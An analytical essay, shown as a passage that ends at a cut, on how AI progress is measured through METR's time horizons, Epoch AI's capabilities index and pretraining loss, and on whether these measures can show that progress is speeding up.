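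METR derives the 80% horizon from the same two numbers, α and β, as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. Suppose the invented model gets better only at very long tasks, which flattens the curve, and the new fit has an α of 2.6 and a β of 0.4. Its 50% horizon rises from 64 to 91 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls from 13 to 8 minutes, even though the model has not become worse at any task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR had too few tasks to fit one for each model.

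### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could do tasks that take people a few seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of just under an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the measure. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, leaving 228, and moved to different testing software. Many models' measured horizons changed even though the models were the same.

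| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of the changes came from the new tasks and from chance. The new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals, but that is a weak test because the intervals were wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the old interval ran from under two hours to more than 21 hours.

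The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days with the new tasks, partly because METR kept its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Over the period since 2023, for which METR had both old and new estimates, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the trend changed slightly because the new tasks cover a slightly different range of difficulty. The pace of progress measured in hours therefore depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

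According to Lee, METR's time horizon estimates kept growing, from about six hours for GPT-5.2 to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months later.

### How METR ran out of tasks

To locate a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it mostly solves and longer ones that it mostly fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR had little data to limit the upper end of its estimate, which explains the wide interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a model succeeds on 60% of the longest tasks, its horizon must lie beyond them, but testers can't tell whether it is 20 hours or 60 without seeing how fast its success rate falls on even longer tasks, which nobody has built.

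METR had already increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January. But it had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. At the top of the scale, the measure therefore relied on few tasks and mostly on estimates of how long they take people.

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Some commentators said that the model had broken the chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the chart had reached its limit only at 50% success and was still far from it at 80% or 95%. He was right that the higher standard was still informative, since Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as about four hours, well inside the range of METR's tasks. But METR draws both horizons from one curve, so uncertainty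 about the longest tasks affects the 80% figure too. Marcus also complained, more broadly, that a chart of 50% success on software tasks is little evidence of reliability or general intelligence.

Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work. This could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

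Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to its old chart, which Kinniment and colleagues replaced with new results on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the new set includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are more like real research, but a program can't check most of them, and experts may disagree about what counts as success. When they do, the pass or fail result that the curve requires becomes a matter of opinion.

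METR has also tried replacing hours with money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person starts to achieve more than a model for the same money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work to make the training 1% faster, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about a 1.5% improvement.

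This measure gives partial credit, and it includes the cost of experiments, which time horizons ignore. But METR regards the human figure as very uncertain, and one contest is a narrow basis for judging a model. It is also not obvious that dollars are a better unit of difficulty than hours.

### Are longer tasks harder for models?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for the models from their successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve to see how that difficulty changed with human time.

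Longer tasks were generally harder for models, so human time is a reasonable guide to difficulty in this set. But difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian's new curve also predicted results held out of the fitting better than METR's formula did.

A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. METR's logarithmic chart shows them as the same distance. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was about 40, so the rise between them probably took less improvement than the chart suggests. METR's data can't show whether there are other flat stretches among tasks longer than those it has tried.

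METR's human times may also be wrong. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Kwa accepts that more skilled people would be faster and that reasonable changes in method could move the horizons by more than a quarter. For instance, METR ignores failed attempts, although someone who gave up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer.

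*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with such errors included. Counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because a constant error cancels out. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every measured horizon would be double the true one. Two models measured at one hour and two hours would really have horizons of half an hour and one hour, but the doubling would have taken the same time. Only errors that change with task length can alter the trend. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best people, whose speed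 would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

Kwa thinks such errors hardly matter over the whole period since 2019, because the lengths of METR's tasks differ by a factor of about 10,000. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the slope. The errors could matter a good deal over a single year, since most of the times for the longest tasks are estimates. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

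### How much depends on a few tasks

During 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five. The original set had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, so solving one or two more of them could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Many tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine learning jobs, and the topics were public, so a developer could easily write or buy similar tasks for training.

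AI companies want their models to be good at machine learning anyway, so a developer can do well on METR's chart without aiming at it. But companies do have a motive to aim at it, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons. Kwa concedes that companies can train a model on almost anything a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real ability, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those the companies train on, which is hard.

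A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was slightly under an hour because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. A company that had trained its model on such contests might have given it a much longer horizon without improving it at anything else.

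The larger January 2026 task set reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its 228 tasks belong to only 79 families of related tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR gives large families less weight.

The criticism is strong against comparisons between two models from the same year, but weaker against the long trend, which runs from seconds to hours and uses many tasks outside the disputed range. A horizon calculated from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, also grew exponentially, doubling about every five months. But in early 2026 the WeirdML horizon was almost four times as long as METR's, so even within machine learning and software, the measured horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

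### Does an hour of one kind of work equal an hour of another?

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that hours are not a sensible way to compare the difficulty of tasks as different as digging a canal across Mexico by hand, persuading a president to end a war and discovering a law of physics. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it doesn't follow that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. The essay adds that the measure doesn't describe differences between people well either, since nobody would explain Isaac Newton's productivity by saying that he had an unusually long time horizon.

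One reply to the essay was that an ability can limit people without limiting machines. Working memory matters a lot in human intelligence, but it would be a poor way to compare aliens who all had plenty of it. A measure could likewise be useful for models and useless for people. Another reply was that METR had observed a regular trend and didn't need a theory of difficulty to justify it. The essay partly accepts this, and notes that even strange measures sometimes predict well. But it questions whether progress on short, well-defined tasks shows when models will manage something like a scientific revolution.

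METR's own 2025 comparison of different kinds of work supports part of the essay's argument. It found similar exponential trends outside software, but very different horizons. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software. Those for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at seeing what was on the screen. That gap amounts to five to seven doublings, or about three to four years of progress at the original pace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of around two hours on software tasks but, by Kwa's estimate, only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

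A participant in the discussion of the essay points out that horizons in METR's comparison differed between fields in their rate of growth as well as their level. If only the levels differed, task length could still serve as a common unit, because a fixed factor would convert between fields, as it does between miles and kilometres. With different growth rates, the conversion factor would change from year to year, and a forecast for one field would need data from that field.

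Task length can fail to predict a model's success even within software. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of real freelance jobs with known prices, which should roughly reflect how many hours each job takes. Yet a job's price did not correlate with how often a model completed it. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

Newer evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help.

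| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success fell with length in both months, as METR's formula predicts. If the typical lengths for the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The March figure is especially rough because it is well below the typical length of even the shorter group. The October figure is far below the 16 hours or more that METR had estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in May. The models come from different companies, and OpenAI's researchers may sometimes have given agents unclear or impossible tasks. But both figures concern software and AI research, and such a large gap is hard to explain if an hour is a fixed unit.

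Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of this spread, since OpenAI didn't hold length constant in the comparison. Still, knowing what a task is probably helps more in predicting whether an agent will succeed than knowing how long it takes.

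Real work also differs from METR's tasks in ways that have little to do with length. Witkin lists several that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others, rarely require careful use of limited resources, and seldom punish a single mistake. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program did the scoring. But progress was similar on the more and less messy tasks, which suggests that messiness affects how long the horizon is more than how fast it grows.

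The ambiguity gets worse for very long tasks. Kwa asks whether a model with a horizon of three years could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involve a multi-turn exchange with a person, so its data can't distinguish these two cases. Most projects that last for months also require people to work together, so a horizon of several months might not describe any job that a single person does now.

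### How well task length agrees with benchmark scores

If the time horizon and a combined benchmark score both measure general progress, they should agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this with its combined score, a single capability number for each model. That number predicted the logarithm of the models' time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks.

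Suppose that models' horizons typically lie three doublings above or below the average. A prediction from the combined score would then typically miss by a factor of about 2.2, and one from a single benchmark with the median R² by a factor of about 3.6. Even with the combined score, a model predicted to have a four-hour horizon could easily have a horizon of two hours or nine.

Naam describes a simple rule for converting ECI scores into time horizons. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. By this rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase. Claude Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would make its 80% horizon about 28 times as long. Forecasters use such conversions to estimate horizons that are too long for METR's older tasks to measure. One estimate that Naam quotes,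 based on Anthropic's internal index, put the horizon of the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

The rule assumes that every doubling of the time horizon takes the same number of capability points, and Nguyen and Fithian's results give a reason to doubt that. If difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, a model should need only a few extra points for several doublings in that range, and more points for each later doubling. A rate averaged over the whole range would then overestimate the newest models' horizons.

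The R² of 0.85 between the two measures is also less surprising than it seems, because both rise with models' release dates, as the benchmark scores in Zhu's study did. Many of the benchmarks behind the combined score test programming or mathematics, where METR found similar horizons. A more demanding check would compare models released within a few months of each other, or test whether the combined score also predicts horizons for visual computer use. Comparing models released so close together is difficult because METR's wide intervals for recent models overlap.

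## Can a single curve show whether progress is speeding up?

The best models since 2023 follow a fairly straight upward line on a chart of Epoch AI's combined index, the ECI. On a chart of METR's time horizon in plain hours, the same models stay close to zero for years and then rise steeply. The two measures put the models in much the same order, but progress appears to speed up sharply only on the second chart. Whether AI progress is speeding up therefore depends on which steps on the chart are counted as equal.

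### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is about four times as hard as corundum, according to an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

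Ranking models requires only an ordinal scale, but measuring whether progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, because it means comparing this year's gain with last year's. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a test in one year, 75% in the next and 90% in the third.

| Year | Score | Odds (right answers per wrong answer) | Log-odds (natural logarithm of the odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
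| 2 | 75% | 3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 90% | 9 | 2.2 |

Progress slows when measured in percentages, with a gain of 25 points followed by one of 15. It is steady in log-odds, which rise by 1.1 each year, and exponential in odds, which triple each year. The three models rank in the same order on all three scales. All three columns are correct, and we can't tell from the scores which one is proportional to ability.

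### Why equal gains in score may not be equal gains in ability

A benchmark's scale depends on which questions its makers chose. FrontierMath has about 300 hard mathematics problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means a model solves about 60 more of them. The model may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. If the benchmark had fewer problems of that kind, the same improvement would have produced a smaller jump.

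Such a test can still show roughly which model is better, or that models can now do something they could not do before. It can't show that AI is "halfway" to automating mathematics. Adding more tests may not help much. If people design most new tests to distinguish between the current leading models, twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may provide no more evidence than a few independent ones.

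Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) distinguishes how well a score measures the tested skill from how well that skill matches the ability people care about. Rough matches are enough to rank models, but not to show how much better one is than another. Even a perfect measurement of the skill may not show this. Sprinting speed has a proper unit, and faster runners tend to be better footballers, but doubling a player's speed would not make them twice as good at football.

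Epoch AI says that a change in the slope of the ECI indicates faster or slower progress. This reading relies on the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability. Lewis found that a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its rank among all models, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index. Ranks are a bad measure of speed, because a company could split one improvement into a hundred small releases and climb a hundred places. A smooth ECI chart is therefore weak evidence that equal increases in the index represent equal gains in capability, though the correlation doesn't prove that the ECI has the same fault as ranks.

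The slopes in Epoch AI's equation differ a lot between benchmarks. If they were all the same, a given gain in capability would multiply a model's odds of a right answer by the same factor on every benchmark, and capability at answering benchmark questions would be measured on a real interval scale. Even then, the scale wouldn't show how question answering relates to ability at other work.

### What if ability were proportional to hours?

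The time horizon may not avoid the problem, even though hours have a true zero and are all the same length. Lewis compares two Claude models released within a few months of each other. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a difference of 426 minutes. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the step between them would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

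Lewis concedes that this may be unfair. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress combined. But the argument doesn't depend on one noisy estimate, because on any measure that keeps doubling, each doubling looks as big as all the progress before it.

Few people would accept this as a description of ability, and most researchers plot the logarithm of the time horizon, which counts every doubling as an equal step. One reason, given by Lewis, is that the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a tenfold difference in hours may reflect a modest difference in skill. METR's engineers did some tasks about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired to time them, but it would be odd to call the engineers ten times as able. On the logarithmic scale, a constant doubling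 time means steady progress, and progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter.

### The change of pace in 2024

The best-known evidence of acceleration comes from Epoch AI, which examined 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new ECI record. The lines fit the data best when they met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

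Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard measures that penalise extra flexibility. Two lines still scored better on both, by a factor of 13.5 on one and 5.7 on the other. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI didn't test a smooth exponential curve, so the pace may have risen gradually.

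*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a similar result on its own scale. The slope rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI estimates that growth in time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. METR's original paper had already noted a possible shift from doubling every seven months to doubling every four.

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and to more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the whole interval estimated for the date of the change. Reasoning models could still explain the change, because Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet. If these models caused a sudden jump, the best-fitting lines would bend somewhat before it.

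Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation. Researchers compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following months. On three of four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact rate.

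The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

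### How often would the method raise a false alarm?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tests whether its method could detect a future acceleration. It simulates models that suddenly begin to improve faster while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising steadily. It then generates noisy scores from the simulation and applies the method to them without specifying when the change happened. An acceleration counts as detected if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by more than a set factor.

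With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection more than the size of the acceleration did, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The researchers then simulated steady progress. The method still flagged an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the pace of progress doubles in 20 of 100 periods and the method detects all 20. At the 38% rate, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so about three in five alarms would be false. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

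The 38% is not the probability that the 2024 change was not real. The measured factor of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2, so the method would not have flagged the change, and the resampling of the ECI data is separate evidence. The simulation also assumed that benchmarks get harder at a steady rate, so it can't show what happens when test makers change the kind of skill they test.

### Estimates that include 2026 models

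The ECI values for 2026 suggest a further change, but only in the second half of the year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the score rose from 150 to 161, or about 13 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, a rise of 13 points in five months. This rough calculation depends on a few models and a short period. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, also leaves open whether the November jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb.

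New editions of the index can also change the measured speed of past progress. GPT-4 scored about 126 in Epoch AI's study of the 2024 acceleration, but 122 in Globaia's November 2026 chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 by definition, so the gain between the two models over the same fifteen months is about 4 points in one edition and 8 in the other.

In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

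The most detailed estimate covers only Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its employees. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which gives the factor of 1.9. According to hugobowne's guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with few links to public ones, so its points are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

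Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speedup factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, part of its later speed came from catching up, and 1.4 may describe the whole field better. But if the rivals had tuned their older models to the benchmarks, those models' scores were too high and 1.4 is too low. METR also warned, according to Infobae, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

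A single large improvement can look like a lasting change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone could reflect a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. METR's data also included newer, unreleased models, which make that explanation harder to defend. But outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

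The distinction greatly affects forecasts. Globaia describes calculations by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 2027 brings about as much progress as two earlier years if the present pace continues. If AI is speeding up its own development and each gain makes the next one faster, the figure is four to five years.

### Does it help that two measures agree?

The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon both steepened in 2024. That agreement makes it less likely that chance or a mistake in one set of scores produced the change. It is much weaker evidence that either scale has equal steps. Both measures use an S-shaped curve to turn successes and failures into a position on a scale, and both rely heavily on programming and reasoning. If one scale is stretched at its upper end, the other probably is too.

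Lewis suggests how this could have happened. Around 2024, test makers began publishing many more benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Adding many such tests to an index gives more weight to the kind of improvement reasoning models bring.

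METR's tasks change in a similar way as they get longer. The shortest are single steps, while most of the longer ones need many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks rises by 5 points, but its score on tasks with ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, rises from 35% to 60%. A model that improves steadily could therefore seem to speed up as it moves from short tasks to long ones. Lewis thinks the best models made that move at about the time the trend steepened.

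WeirdML, whose tasks have a gentler slope, showed no acceleration. That result fits this account and Epoch AI's equally well, and Lewis describes the evidence as far from conclusive. Reasoning models may have caused a real acceleration that the new tests then made look larger than it was.

Some comparisons of speed avoid the problem because they time different developers over the same stretch of the scale. In Epoch AI's study, OpenAI took 11 months to go from 128.3 (GPT-4o, May 2024) to 146.8 (o3, April 2025). Anthropic took 15 months to go from 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 146.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). OpenAI started lower, finished higher and took less time, so it was faster on any scale that keeps the models in this order, though the scores are close enough that the order is somewhat uncertain. More importantly, the frontier as a whole passes each stretch only once, so this method can't show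 whether it is speeding up.

### The comparison with temperature

Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at water's freezing and boiling points but disagree in between, because the liquids expand differently. Early researchers couldn't tell which liquid expanded evenly without already having a correct temperature scale.

In the nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat to define temperature without relying on any particular liquid. His definition uses an ideal engine, which takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and releases the rest to a cold body. The ratio of the heat taken in to the heat released depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine is made of. If the engine takes in twice as much heat as it releases, the hot body has twice the absolute temperature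 of the cold one.

People learned a great deal from imperfect thermometers and used them to develop the theory that later corrected them, so today's disagreement between AI scales doesn't rule out a better one. Researchers can also repeat tests on an AI model far more easily than on a person. Lewis mentions the regular relationship between training computation and prediction error as a possible starting point for a theory.

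AI measurement is worse off in other respects. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas progress that looks like a straight line on the ECI looks like an exponential curve when measured by the time horizon in hours. Thermometers also had fixed points in the freezing and boiling of water, which don't depend on who is measuring. AI has few such fixed points, because people choose benchmarks partly by whether they separate the latest models. And no existing theory predicts the effect of doubling capability, as the theory of heat does for doubling temperature.

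Even a successful theory might not answer the question people are asking. Absolute temperature is a well-defined quantity, but a ten-degree rise can be pleasant in spring and dangerous in a heatwave. Similarly, AI capability measured in a theoretical unit could grow steadily while its economic effects or its dangers accelerated.

### Are straight lines and good forecasts enough?

A practical reply is that a scale needs no deeper justification if progress on it forms a straight line and the line predicts what happens next. The straight line alone is not enough, because anyone can produce one for past progress by giving each year's best model a score equal to the year. Nobody could use that scale to predict what next year's model could do.

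Predictions are a better test because researchers can convert a position on the scale back into expected scores on particular benchmarks and check them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* projected its trend of 0.55 units a year to about 4.4 units in October 2028. On that line, the best model in November 2026 should have been at about 3.35. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 converts to roughly 3.66, about seven months ahead of the trend. An extrapolation from September 2024 would also have been slightly too low for the following year, though the straight line was a useful guide both times.

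These misses are evidence that the earlier trend failed to hold on this scale. Someone who had used the trend to plan would have been surprised by how soon models reached particular scores. But the misses don't establish that ability itself accelerated, since the same results might have formed a straight line on a scale with a compressed upper end. The dates may be all that matters for planning, but a claim that AI research has become twice as productive also depends on how much improvement each step on the scale represents.

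Forecasters can also be wrong about causes even when they read the curve sensibly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd weighed benchmark results against revenue, computing prices and researcher productivity in spring 2026. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. By November, METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, though it called that figure substantially uncertain. Evidence about how the work gets done is a useful check on the curve because it doesn't depend on the ECI having equal steps.

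### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

A more radical objection is that intelligence may not be a quantity, in which case even a better scale could not measure how much of it a system has. The essay in Notes from the Circus relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be added as well as ordered. Length meets this condition because two lengths of one metre make a length of two metres. Michell accused psychologists of assigning numbers to mental abilities without first showing that amounts of those abilities can be added in this way.

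IQ illustrates the problem. It gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group, so it has no true zero, and someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but the essay cites a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues that explains this without a single underlying quantity. In the model, separate abilities help one another develop, so a child who improves at one tends to improve at the others.

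In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence mathematically as an agent's expected performance across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. But what counts as simple depends on the choice of a reference computer. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that a different choice can change how agents rank, which is a worse problem than lacking a unit. AIXI, the perfect agent under the original measure, can score near the bottom, while an agent that does nothing can score near the top.

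These arguments show that nobody has established that intelligence is a quantity, but they don't rule it out. The result about reference computers applies to one very abstract definition, and most models rank in a fairly consistent order across real benchmarks. Many useful measurements also don't meet Michell's standard. Still, the objection is a good reason to distrust phrases such as "twice as intelligent".

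If the objection is right, the question of whether intelligence is speeding up has no answer, but many narrower questions do. People can measure whether the cost of a given piece of work is falling faster than before, or whether each new model takes less time to develop. Cost and time have proper units, though neither measures everything people mean by progress.

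## Is pretraining loss a better single measure?

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text or code that developers held back from its training. It too has a proper unit, and developers can calculate it for weak and strong models alike without writing test questions. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers progress on it the best guide to how AI is advancing, and wants developers to agree on limits that use it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 that loss misses much recent progress and would make a poor limit on its own.

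### How to calculate it

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. This is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The pretraining loss is the average over all N tokens, and perplexity expresses the same quantity in another form:

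loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The losses are 0.69 and 2.08, so the average is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the average loss log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

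A model can predict more tokens correctly and still have a higher loss. Suppose every token in a text has only two possible values. A model that always gives its choice a probability of 60%, and is right 60% of the time, has a loss of 0.67. A model that always gives its choice a probability of 95%, but is right only 70% of the time, has a loss of 0.93, because each mistake means it gave the correct value a probability of only 5%. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its perplexity improves only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

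### Why one prediction score might reflect many abilities

Text and code contain the results of many kinds of mental work. A model needs the answer to a physics problem to predict the last line of its solution, and knowing what a program is for helps the model predict the program's next line. Improvement at any of these kinds of work lowers the same average loss.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) gives a mathematical version of this argument, which links loss to how long a model can pass for human. Suppose a perfect judge reads text that a person wrote and tries to tell whether it came from a person or a model. The evidence the judge gains per token is, on average, the model's loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. If that gap is 0.10, the judge needs about 46 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a human author (ln 100 is 4.6), and if it is 0.05,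 about 92. The subject of the text doesn't matter, so a model with lower loss can imitate people for longer on whatever they write about.

But useful work evidently doesn't require near-perfect imitation of people. Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Models now produce new mathematics for a tiny fraction of that.

A large improvement can also barely change the average, because most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in 200 depends on reasoning, and a new model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 10% to 90%. Its loss falls by only 0.011 (ln 9 divided by 200). A model that got slightly better at predicting punctuation and variable names could show the same drop.

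Loss is less likely to saturate than a test, since a long text always includes some tokens that even the best models predict poorly. But loss can't fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, such as an arbitrary name for a variable, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible loss on a text is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the lowest possible loss is 0.40, the same fall removes 22% of it. Equal drops in loss are always equal improvements in prediction, but they may reflect different gains in ability.

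### Pachocki's case

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Developers normally keep these figures secret. The percentages in the table are geometric means derived from the log-perplexities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

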